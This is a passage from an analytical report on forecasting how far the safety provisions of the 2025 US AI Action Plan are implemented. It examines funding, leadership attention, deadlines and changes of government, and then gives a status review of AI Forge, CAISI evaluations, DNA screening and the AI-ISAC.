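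Progress on a provision may also lead to appropriations. Congress finds it easier to continue a programme that has staff, users and supporters than to start one, so a budget line is partly a sign that work is already under way, and it would predict implementation even if the additional money made no difference. Genesis and NAIRR suggest that a dedicated appropriation isn't required, but they are well-known successes, and provisions that agencies quietly dropped for lack of money are much harder to find.

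A better test would compare provisions of similar cost and difficulty, some of which Congress funded and some of which it narrowly declined to fund. No audit of AI directives has done this. CAISI may allow a small version of this test, because NIST has stated in advance how many reports to expect with and without the funding increase. If Congress provides the money and CAISI still publishes only the four reports expected without it, something other than money was holding it back.

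Until there is such a comparison, a missing appropriation should count as strong evidence against a provision only if the task is expensive and the agency has little money to redirect. It should barely lower the forecast for DARPA's interpretability programme, which the agency could pay for from its research budget. It should lower the forecast much more for a provision that would have CAISI test every frontier model, because NIST has asked for more than twice CAISI's current budget to publish eight reports a year.

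## Leadership attention, deadlines and changes of leader

An agency with willing officials and enough money can still fail to implement a provision because other work comes first. What officials work on first depends a good deal on what their superiors keep asking about.

### How attention reaches an official

Suppose a manager at NIST has thirty tasks, from statutes, orders, plans and superiors, and enough staff for ten. If nobody asks about a task, the manager loses nothing by putting it off. If a senior official keeps asking, the manager needs something new to report each time. A deadline makes it clear when the task is late, and public reporting lets journalists and members of Congress notice the delay. Officials also pay more attention when their promotion or job depends on the result.

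These pressures work best together. Officials can ignore a date that nobody checks, and a minister who holds monthly meetings without independent data has to rely on the department's own account of its progress.

Attention from leaders mostly moves effort from one task to another. If a manager can finish only ten tasks and a call from the White House moves a new one into the top ten, another drops out. A forecaster who raises the probability that one provision will be implemented because leaders care about it should therefore slightly lower the probabilities for other provisions that depend on the same staff.

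### The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit

In 2001 Tony Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, the best-known body for applying this kind of pressure. Michael Barber led it until 2005, and it tracked a short list of targets in health, education, crime and transport. Departments graphed the progress they expected, the unit compared the graphs with incoming data, and Blair questioned ministers about the results at regular meetings. The unit had only a few dozen staff and no programme money, so most of its influence came from the time Blair gave it.

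One target was for hospitals in England to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, found that waiting times improved dramatically. They looked for signs that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting other work or gaming the measure, and found none. However, Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, described several kinds of gaming in the wider system of health targets, including ambulance services that altered recorded response times to get them under an eight-minute limit.

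Health spending was also rising fast in these years, so money could explain some of the improvement. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper et al., 2008) compared England with Scotland, where spending also rose but managers did not face the same published targets and threats to their jobs. Long waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. This is fairly good evidence that pressure on managers had a separate effect, but it cannot show how much the Delivery Unit added to the effect of the targets.

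The delivery unit method suits some AI provisions much better than others. Hospitals treat patients every day, so Blair could see within weeks whether waiting times were falling. A delivery unit could press DARPA to launch an interpretability programme, but that happens only once. The unit would have little to track afterwards, because there is no agreed measure of how well operators can predict a model's failures.

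The short list also matters because no leader can hold regular meetings about all 103 recommendations in the AI Action Plan, and OSTP has only about 33 staff to coordinate them. A forecaster should therefore find out whether somebody senior regularly reviews a provision, and how long those reviews will last. The coalition government that took office in 2010, for example, closed the Delivery Unit within months.

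### What deadlines do

Congress and the courts often set deadlines for agencies to issue regulations. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, studied these deadlines across federal agencies and found that they speed up regulation only modestly. They also warn that an agency in a hurry may cut back on consultation or analysis, which can make the regulation worse.

A President's deadline is weaker than one in a statute, because outsiders can rarely enforce an executive order in court. If the President and his staff notice that an agency has missed the date, they can do something about it, but usually no one else can.

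Setting a deadline is not enough to ensure that agencies act, as Donald Trump's first months in office show. By early July 2017, 36 deadlines from his orders and memoranda had passed. The Intercept's *Donald Trump Keeps Missing His Own Deadlines* confirmed that agencies had met 18 of them, or 50%. Agencies did not reply about some of the other 18, so the true rate may be higher. Stanford HAI confirmed a similar rate, 52%, 90 days after Biden's AI order.

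Many of the 2017 tasks were reports to the President, which are hard for outsiders to check. Sixteen of these reports had come due, and the public could read two of them. The Defense Department told The Intercept that its overdue report on international cybersecurity would be classified when finished.

Several of the missed deadlines were only delays. The Department of Homeland Security published an immigration report 19 days late. Interim recommendations on the opioid crisis, due on 27 June, appeared on 31 July. The Commerce Department missed a 30 June deadline for its report on steel imports because the analysis was harder than officials had expected. It delivered the report in January 2018, and Trump imposed steel tariffs two months later. The correct forecast for the June deadline was "no", even though the President cared about the report and eventually got it.

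Deadlines have not reliably produced AI safety measures either. In May 2025 Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the government's framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA within 90 days. The deadline passed without a replacement, even though the work was cheap and the order named the official responsible.

As with named owners, part of the apparent value of a deadline probably comes from selection. Drafters tend to set deadlines for tasks they think an agency can finish, so adding a deadline to a difficult provision may help much less than comparing provisions with and without deadlines suggests.

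### The order to rename AI

*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September, made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's term for AI. The order is an example of a change that a President cares a lot about and that costs almost nothing. Agencies could comply without money from Congress or agreement from outsiders, and anybody can check their websites to see whether they have.

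Agencies have to use the new term, "super intelligence", in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and documents agencies had already issued keep the old wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The new term covers the same technology. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

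Trump kept returning to the subject, which gave officials good reason to think that their use of the term was being watched. He called people who still use the old term "the enemy", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. On 27 October he criticised the Wall Street Journal for not adopting the new term and suggested that a stricter rule was coming. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reports a concern that the term could become a test of political loyalty. The administration had earlier barred Associated Press journalists from some White House events after the news agency declined to adopt "Gulf of America".

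NIST reacted fastest. Its main AI web page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and staff last modified it on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. By 2 October NIST had also posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

NASA's leaders pressed their staff to go faster. Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), an article based on internal documents and recordings of meetings, takes its title from a remark it quotes. By 6 November the agency had retitled its public explainer on AI *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), but a note on the page still described the changeover as unfinished.

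NASA had moved even faster under similar pressure in January 2025. Trump signed an order against diversity programmes on 20 January, and staff had until 5 p.m. on 22 January to remove related terms from external websites. One employee told 404 Media that it was a "drop everything and get it done task".

The Pentagon took longer to change its terminology. A day after the order, it used the old terminology to announce an initiative called Project Meridian, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still said "AI" in an interview on 3 October. On 13 November, 45 days after the order, the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

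After almost ten weeks, Giella found officials "mostly compliant". The State Department described its Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times later on the same page. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names, although the research teams may have chosen those names. In early November, the health department's recent press releases did not use the new term.

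Two tasks at NIST also allow a rough comparison between work that had the President's attention and work that did not. Eight months after the Action Plan came out, the agency still had not revised its AI risk framework, but it changed the title of its web page within a day of the renaming order. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since NIST normally consults the public before revising a framework but not before retitling a page. Still, consultation probably would not have delayed the revision this long if Trump had been posting about the framework every week.

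The Pentagon followed the order to rename its AI office but did not manage the harder task of staying as open about who was responsible for the work. It said the office's programmes, requests for bids and partnerships would continue unchanged under the new name. The office's redesigned website lists only two leaders, where earlier versions named more. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, the military's main AI platform for command and battlefield intelligence.

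The legal definition is a better test, because Kratsios may need to consult other agencies and work out how it would affect existing statutes. His 60 days ended on 28 November, but the draft goes to the President, so Kratsios could finish it on time without the public knowing.

A leader's attention helps most when neglect is the main reason a provision would otherwise fail. Suppose two provisions each have a 30% chance of being carried out. One is a guidance document, and neglect accounts for 60 percentage points of its 70% risk of failure. The other is a testing programme that needs scarce experts, and neglect accounts for only 20 points. If a President's interest removes three-quarters of the risk from neglect, the guidance document's chance rises to 75% and the testing programme's to only 45%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the speed of the renaming is a poor guide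 to how quickly CAISI could test every frontier model.

### Attention that bypasses the plan

Leaders who become worried about AI may act outside the plan they have already published. In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although Trump's order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

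These measures overlap with the Action Plan, which recommends that CAISI test frontier models for national-security risks. Early access to models makes such tests easier. But the plan doesn't recommend taking an American company's model off the market. Commerce was responding to two particular models, and it used an existing legal power.

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Leadership attention can speed up an output but also give leaders a reason to keep it private.

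Trump announced an "AI Force" on social media on 20 September. Two weeks later he named four officials to lead the group, by then called the Super Intelligence Force. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. By mid-October the group had started work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

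On 3 December the Force's chairs and company leaders agreed on dates for four central goals of a non-binding accord, according to a Semafor story in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

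Trump's announcement of the Force and these deadlines were less than eleven weeks apart. Unlike the Action Plan, the accord has dates, so it will be an unusually good test of whether dates and senior attention can make up for not being legally binding, at least for easy first steps. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract that lets the auditor see very little, so the forecaster should decide in advance whether such a contract counts as implementation.

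This kind of attention can help or hurt a plan's provisions. White House officials who want models tested quickly may give CAISI more influence, and CAISI staff have already been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). But if the same few experts spend their time on urgent tests, they will have less time for slower work such as writing guidelines. The government could become much more active on AI safety while the implementation rate of its AI plan hardly changes.

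### What survives a change of President

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Three days later he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and to have them suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The safety work had mixed fortunes:

| Work under or alongside Biden's order | What happened after the revocation |
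|---|---|
| Reports to the government by developers of the most powerful models | The requirement lost its basis. Commerce had proposed a regulation to make it regular but had not issued a final one. |
| NIST guides to generative AI risks and secure software | NIST had finished both in July 2024, and the revocation did not withdraw them. |
| OMB's rules for agencies' own use of AI | OMB replaced them in April 2025, but kept chief AI officers, inventories and safeguards for high-impact uses. |
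| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Trump ordered a revision or replacement, which missed its deadline. |
| The pilot of the National AI Research Resource | NSF and its partners continued it. |
| The AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department kept it under a new name and with changed priorities. |

Finished outputs lasted better than continuing duties. Once NIST has published a guide, companies can keep using it without further work by government. The reporting requirement depended on officials continuing to demand information from companies, which had little reason to keep supplying it after the order ended. OMB's rules also continued in part because agencies had to manage their own AI systems whoever was President.

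The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's order partly because its existence did not depend on that order. When it became CAISI in June 2025, the Commerce Department put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness, but the office remained the government's main contact for testing companies' models.

A 2024 forecasting question about whether "the AI Safety Institute" would exist in 2026 could have been hard to resolve. It is better to ask whether a federal office will still test frontier models, and to require a minimum number of published evaluations or a similar sign of activity. By November 2026 CAISI still had staff and a budget but had stopped publishing its research, so the office's survival is weak evidence of how much of its work remains public.

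In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower found that presidents are more likely to revoke an order when they are ideologically further from the president who signed it. Biden's AI order fits that pattern. Her finding is about whether an order stays in force, but an agency can keep doing the work after the order is revoked or neglect it for years while the order is in force.

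The risk therefore depends heavily on when the question closes. The next presidential inauguration is in January 2029, three and a half years after the Action Plan came out, so there is little risk that a new President will affect a question that closes in July 2027. The risk is greater for the later stages of a provision, because DARPA could issue a call for interpretability research under one President and still be waiting for useful results under the next.

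When Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, the new government kept the AI Safety Institute that Rishi Sunak had founded the year before, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. But in August 2024 ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying their predecessors had never set aside the money. The government revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. The institute, which already had staff and work under way, survived the change of government much more easily than the computing projects, which had no budget.

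A law would protect CAISI better than another order could, because a new President could not revoke it without Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would put a regulator with power over advanced models in the Commerce Department. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the department could block dangerous models, and CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising the administration's current approach. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a hostile administration could still understaff CAISI or slow its use of its powers.

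### Signs that attention is fading

Leaders can lose interest in a recommendation without announcing it, whereas a President has to sign something to revoke an order. The forecaster therefore has to look for smaller signs of lost interest.

A provision can become less likely to be implemented when the people who wrote it leave. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Action Plan at OSTP, left the government in August 2025, weeks after it was published. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed its introduction, stepped down as the White House's AI czar in 2026, according to *First Came Space Force. Now Prepare For AI Force* (Yildirim, 2026). DARPA and NSF still set up AI Forge. The departures mattered less because the work by then belonged to agencies that had their own reasons to do it. When a provision has no lead agency, a departure should lower the forecast much more, because the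 drafter may be the only person who remembers the provision.

A halt in progress reports is another sign of declining political attention. If an agency that has published quarterly updates skips two, somebody has probably stopped asking for them. Forecasters should still look for other explanations. CAISI stopped publishing its research in the same year that the White House took a closer interest in its staff, so it may have stopped because of too much political attention rather than too little.

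Speeches and testimony are easy to search. Agency heads usually list the programmes they are proud of when they testify before Congress, and a programme that is listed one year and missing the next has probably become a lower priority. According to Wiley, Kratsios highlighted model testing and evaluation in a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, which suggests that work like CAISI's was still among the administration's priorities. Each speech has to be compared with earlier ones on the same subject. Presidents rarely mention interpretability, so its absence from another speech is hardly evidence that priorities have changed.

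The size of the adjustment depends on how much work is left. Suppose an agency has a 15% chance of finishing a task in any month when leaders are pressing for it, and a 5% chance otherwise. Its chance of finishing within a year is 86% under constant pressure and 46% with none. If the task is unfinished after three months and the pressure looks likely to continue, the chance of finishing in the remaining nine months is 77%. If the forecaster then learns that leaders have stopped pressing, that chance falls to 37%.

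The fall should be much smaller for a programme that has already signed contracts. Universities with DARPA grants can continue interpretability research for years even if no one in the White House mentions it, as long as the agency keeps paying them.

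## What happened to the safety provisions of the 2025 US AI Action Plan

By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the White House published the AI Action Plan, DARPA's interpretability programme had progressed further than most of the plan's safety provisions. Universities had been able to apply for its funding since the summer, but there was no sign that any had received it. CAISI had published evaluations of several AI models. When outsiders last checked, they could find no results from other safety provisions, including two on biosecurity.

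### AI Forge, from one sentence to a call for proposals

The plan's recommendation on interpretability named DARPA as the lead agency, with two partners and three research subjects, and DARPA kept both partners and all three subjects. DARPA quotes the recommendation in its guide for university teams, and it chose the research problems partly from conversations with the people who wrote the plan. It probably wanted the job, because it had worked on similar subjects before. It ran a programme on explaining AI decisions from 2017 to 2021, and another on defending models against deliberate deception.

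DARPA's first known step was a workshop in January 2026, six months after the plan. It brought together eight frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of problems that matter for national security but that companies have little commercial reason to solve.

On 1 June 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge and released the list as a report with 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA plans to revisit the challenges every six months. NSF calls AI Forge a joint programme with DARPA, in close collaboration with CAISI, so both partners named in the plan took part.

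The same day, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave them three weeks to reply and offered no money yet. Each university could send one reply of up to eight pages, approved by a senior administrator. DARPA asked about research expertise and computing facilities, and whether the university had ever signed a government-funded subcontract within 30 days of being selected. It expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. In a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the programme manager, Matthew Marge, told researchers that the replies would inform a call for abstracts. That call would lead to the first "Pitch Day", where teams present their proposals.

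Nearly 130 replies came in, which DARPA treats as proof of urgent national demand for the programme. But replying committed a university to nothing and put it on a list of possible recipients. The number of full applications would be a better measure of demand, but it doesn't seem to be public.

The first funding cycle moved much faster than the preparations for it. The nonprofit Riverside Research handles the applications, and the company GovSignals runs the website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the steps. A university submits a five-page abstract, and a governing council chooses which teams go to Pitch Day and then which of them win. Riverside Research then negotiates a subcontract with each winner, which has 12 months to do the work and must demonstrate its results to the council.

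Projects in the first cycle could cost up to $1.5 million each, including salaries and overheads, half the $3 million DARPA had mentioned in June. However, applicants had to leave cloud computing out of their main total, so a project's full cost could be higher. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the first cycle had closed by 27 August, a little over nine weeks after the universities' replies were due.

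DARPA then released a second set of challenges. The autumn version of GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine of them in four areas. The fourth area, AI assurance, is new and covers how to verify difficult results from AI systems and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The page is undated, but it uses CAISI's new name and gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule, so it must come from the weeks before that. GovSignals expects a new call for proposals about every six months.

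### Whether anyone has received money

No university or agency seems to have announced an AI Forge award by early December 2026. The forum's website showed zero active projects in August, which may have been either an outdated placeholder or the correct number. The same page showed 129 participating institutions, which looks like a real count, and zero open challenges, which makes sense if the first cycle had just closed. Several selection steps also followed the application deadline, so active projects were unlikely by August.

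The lack of news since then is more informative, because universities like to publicise grants and AI Forge funds unclassified research whose results they are supposed to share under open licences. If there was a 50% chance that Riverside Research had signed at least one subcontract by early December, and a 70% chance that outsiders would know about a signed subcontract, then finding no news lowers the probability that it had signed one to 23%. If outsiders had only a 40% chance of knowing, that probability would be 38%. These inputs are guesses, but an unannounced award is likely enough that "no known award" is a safer description than "no award".

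AI Forge reached the second rung of the ladder of completion, an issued output, in the summer of 2026, when universities could apply for funding. The third rung requires funded teams to be doing the research. If Riverside Research signs the first subcontracts in January 2027, those teams will finish around January 2028. The fourth rung requires operators of AI systems to be better able to predict when a model will fail. That would come later, because someone would have to turn the research into tools and operators would have to use them.

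AI Forge also shows that the sample forecasting question about this provision was too narrow, because it required a call for proposals to appear on an agency's website by 23 July 2027. DARPA's request for information doesn't qualify, because it states that it is not a formal solicitation. Riverside Research sent the call to members of the forum, and GovSignals hosts the programme's application pages. A strict reader could therefore resolve the question "no" even though the programme opened for applications almost a year before the deadline. A better question would have accepted a call from an agency or any organisation acting for it.

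### How much of the programme is interpretability

DARPA could run AI Forge for years and fund very little interpretability research. Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with strong groups in several areas has to choose between them. Five of the 15 challenges in the first report were about interpretability, but only two of the nine in the second set are. One is about predicting failures early enough to act, and the other about establishing what caused them.

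Part of this drop is due to relabelling. The first report put the evaluation of AI systems that do scientific research under interpretability, but a very similar challenge now comes under AI assurance. A count of interpretability projects by official heading would fall even if DARPA funded the same work.

The programme could launch without funding interpretability, so the two need separate forecasts. If DARPA's partners make six awards in a cycle, and each is equally likely to go to any challenge, the chance that none goes to interpretability is 9% under the first list and 22% under the second. The governing council will probably try to cover every area, which would make both figures too high.

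The sums are also small. Six awards at the first cycle's cap would total $9 million, and an equal split between the three areas would give interpretability $3 million. The Wilson Center reports that NSF is putting $380 million into a national network of automated laboratories, which the Action Plan also recommended. A tracker would give both provisions the same status once each had a call for proposals.

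Only American universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, and lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Companies can take part as partners if Riverside Research approves, but the national laboratories can't take part. Much of the best-known interpretability research comes from AI companies and independent nonprofits, so the programme can draw on that expertise only through partnerships.

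### Model evaluations

The plan has about ten recommendations on evaluating AI models, most of which involve CAISI. The two most important for safety are that CAISI test frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, and that it assess the dangers of using foreign adversaries' AI systems in the American economy.

The Wilson Center lists three CAISI publications, all on Chinese models: evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute. The recommendation on adversaries' systems has therefore at least partly reached the second rung. It also includes assessing hidden backdoors, how widely Americans have adopted foreign AI, and the state of international competition. The assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities covers only a small part of this.

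CAISI's progress on American models is much harder to assess. Under the recommendation, CAISI is supposed to evaluate them but doesn't have to publish the results, so it could comply fully without leaving any public evidence. It also has reasons not to publish, since a detailed report on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could reveal company secrets or help an attacker. CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test an American model before release, whereas it can download and test Chinese models whose developers release the weights without asking anyone. Its publications may therefore reflect which results are easy to obtain and release more than how it spends its time.

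Nobody outside government can say whether the published evaluations have changed any decisions. The Wilson Center found no public record of agencies using them, and suggests this may be because the AI industry is confused about which benchmarks matter. A simpler explanation is that agencies rarely publish their reasons for not buying something. To predict whether agencies will use the evaluations, forecasters need a public sign of use, such as a purchasing rule or contract notice that cites one of them.

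The plan also asks CAISI and its partners to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" a set of national-security evaluations. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so it is unclear whether this work is continuing. The centre may be updating its tests in private, but if it doesn't resume publishing, outsiders will soon have results only for outdated models.

Work has at least started on most of the smaller recommendations on evaluation, including those on guidelines and twice-yearly meetings. According to the Wilson Center, NSF has funded testbeds for AI in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems. The plan recommends these testbeds partly to help researchers bring products to market, so they are only loosely a safety measure.

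The plan's recommendation to "prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers" at CAISI and other agencies is difficult to score because an agency can prioritise recruitment and still shrink. NIST formally made recruitment a priority by requesting 34 new posts, but CAISI was losing staff in the same year. A forecaster would do better to ask how many technical staff the centre employs on a given date.

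### Biosecurity

The plan's two biosecurity recommendations on DNA companies are enforced screening of orders and the mechanism for sharing information about suspicious customers.

The plan's screening recommendation goes beyond a rule that already existed. According to the Wilson Center, a 2024 framework requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from providers that attest to following set practices on screening, reporting, record-keeping and cybersecurity. The plan recommends "enforcement mechanisms" instead of voluntary attestation, and it covers all federally funded scientific research, not just the life sciences.

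The Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with enforcement mechanisms as of 27 August 2026. The replacement Trump ordered in May 2025 was more than a year late by then. This delay is easier to explain than a delay in most paperwork, because replacing attestation with enforcement requires the government to decide who will check the companies' screening and what happens to those that fail, and OSTP has very few staff for either job.

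A forecasting question on this provision has to mention enforcement. Otherwise, the answer to whether federally funded researchers must use companies that screen orders could be "yes" because of the 2024 framework, even if the government had done nothing new.

The auditors also found no mechanism for companies to share information about their customers. OSTP could have held private talks about one, but a working system would be harder to hide because staff at several companies would have to know about it. Companies may be reluctant to join because they would have to tell competitors who their customers are. This raises questions of privacy and competition law that OSTP cannot settle just by bringing the companies together.

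Both findings only cover the period up to 27 August. They are good evidence that neither provision had produced any public output after thirteen months, but OSTP or another agency could have acted since then.

### The national research plan

The Action Plan also recommends prioritizing interpretability, control and robustness in the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending. Work on that document began before the Action Plan came out. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), OSTP asked the public on 29 April 2025 how to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 version and closed the consultation a month later. The new version is supposed to cover the next three to five years.

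OSTP does not seem to have published the research plan, although the consultation closed more than eighteen months ago. In August 2026 The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) referred to an AI plan that OSTP "still owes", which may or may not be this one. The research plan had looked likely to be completed because it needs no construction and little money, previous administrations had published three versions that OSTP could use as a model, and the National AI Initiative Act calls for regular updates.

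If OSTP does publish the plan, someone will still have to judge whether it makes interpretability a priority. A reasonable test is whether interpretability has its own heading or appears in the document's list of top priorities, rather than getting a passing mention among dozens of topics.

DARPA chose AI Forge's research challenges and invited applications without a new national research plan to follow. The plan's delay has therefore done little harm to this programme, although a published priority might have helped persuade other agencies to fund interpretability too.

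### The hackathon

The White House (2025) also recommended a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities. The Defense Department, the Energy Department, CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and NSF "should coordinate" it with academic partners. The plan names no lead agency and gives no date.

It is unclear whether the hackathon has taken place. Any one of the five named bodies could afford to organise it, but each could reasonably expect another to do so. It is also difficult to check, because federal agencies and universities hold many events that they call hackathons. An event should count only if several of the named bodies ran it together and the participants tested AI systems for safety or security. AI Forge's Pitch Day involves three of the five bodies but would not qualify, because teams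 go there to propose research.

### The centre for sharing AI security threats

The Action Plan recommends an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure. DHS is to lead the work, in collaboration with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Companies in one industry use an ISAC to warn each other about security threats, and banks, electricity companies and others have had them for decades.

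On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, described work on the AI information-sharing center as an "ongoing policy dialogue". He knew of no timeline for completing it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also said the administration was "absolutely committed" to supporting the industry and wanted to "get that relationship right". There seems to be no later public update.

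That puts the AI-ISAC on the first rung at most. It had looked at least as promising as the interpretability programme, since it had a firm verb ("establish"), a named lead and a suitable host agency that already shares threat information. But an ISAC is useful only if companies join it and disclose their own weaknesses, and they have to agree on who runs it, who pays and what the government may see. CISA also lost about a third of its staff during 2025, which may have slowed the work.

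### The provisions compared

The table shows the latest public evidence on eight of the plan's safety provisions. The plan gives no dollar amount for any of them, so the third column shows what is known or likely about their cost.

| Provision | Owner in the plan | Money | Output required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability programme (AI Forge) | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | A research programme | Output issued by August 2026; no known award |
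| Interpretability as a priority in the national research plan | None named; OSTP is responsible for the plan | Staff time | A published plan that makes it a priority | Started; no published plan known |
| Hackathon | Five federal bodies, no lead | Low | A joint testing event | Unclear |
| Tests of American frontier models | CAISI | Part of CAISI's small budget | Evaluations, public or not | Extent not public |
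| Assessments of foreign AI systems | CAISI | Part of CAISI's small budget | Evaluations, public or not | Output issued for three Chinese models; use unknown |
| AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director | Not known | An operating centre | Under discussion in February 2026; no later news |
| Enforced screening of DNA orders | None named | Low to write, higher to enforce | A requirement with enforcement | Not found by 27 August 2026 |
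| Sharing of information about DNA customers | OSTP | Low | A working mechanism | Not found by 27 August 2026 |

In these cases, having a named lead is only loosely associated with having an output. AI Forge and the foreign assessments, the two provisions with a clear output, both have a named lead, but so do the AI-ISAC and the sharing of customer information, which have no known output. Leaving out the hackathon and the American tests, whose status is unclear, the other two provisions have neither a lead nor a known output. If two of these six provisions were picked at random, there would be a 40% chance that both had a named lead, so the pattern is no reason to change one's mind about whether a lead matters.

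Cost was a poor predictor of which of these provisions were implemented. OSTP could have published a research plan or convened the DNA companies using little more than its staff's time, while AI Forge needs millions of dollars and CAISI's tests need scarce experts. But DARPA and CAISI already had money and staff available for that kind of work. This fits the evidence from other programmes that an agency with room in its budget can start without a new appropriation.

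An agency's own interest in the task fits the outcomes better. DARPA had funded related research for years, and CAISI was already testing models when the plan came out. A forecaster could have known both facts in July 2025. The AI-ISAC is harder to explain this way, because sharing information about threats is central to CISA's job. Either CISA was less interested than its mission suggests, or interest wasn't enough.

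The number of outside agreements a provision needs could explain what happened to the AI-ISAC. The AI-ISAC and the customer-sharing mechanism both need competing companies to cooperate indefinitely, while CAISI can test a downloaded model without anyone's permission. DARPA needed companies too, but it could start with a workshop and bring them in gradually. The number of outside agreements doesn't explain why the research plan still hasn't appeared, since that plan needs agreement only within the government.

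Presidential attention and deadlines add little to predictions of which provisions get implemented. Trump has taken a close interest in frontier models but has shown no sign of following AI Forge, which still moved ahead. Of these tasks, only replacing the DNA framework had a deadline, set by a separate order, and OSTP missed the deadline.

OSTP is also responsible for the research plan, the late DNA framework and the customer-sharing talks. Its small staff alone might explain all three delays, without reference to costs or agreements. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison with similar tasks at a larger office, but these eight provisions don't include any.

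The plan has at least ten more provisions that relate to safety, such as DHS guidance on vulnerabilities specific to AI and an intelligence-community standard for checking that AI systems are reliable. Scoring them the same way would help, particularly if the scorer recorded each agency's earlier work before looking up what happened. But even twenty provisions would share one President, one coordinating office and the same two years, so we would learn less from them than from twenty provisions in different plans.

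The evidence also comes from different dates, which can make one provision look more successful than another. The latest news on the AI-ISAC is from February 2026. AI Forge had held a workshop by then but had not published its research challenges or asked universities for anything, so an outside auditor might have rated the two provisions as equally implemented. By the end of August, AI Forge had 129 participating universities and had closed its first call for proposals.

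## Turning the evidence into a probability

A forecaster who knows a provision's owner, budget and political support still has to combine these facts into one probability. It needs to be a number because readers interpret words such as "likely" differently and nobody can score them afterwards. Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) recommends that US intelligence officials use explicit percentages.

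### The procedure

1. Fix the rung and the date, such as an output issued by 23 July 2027.
2. Choose a base rate from provisions like this one, measured at the same rung and over a similar period. It is best to do this before studying the provision closely. The forecasting lesson *Base Rates and Reference Classes* warns that a forecaster who makes many arbitrary choices in defining a base rate can end up with the answer they already favoured.
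3. Adjust the rate for each predictor, such as whether the lead agency has its own money.
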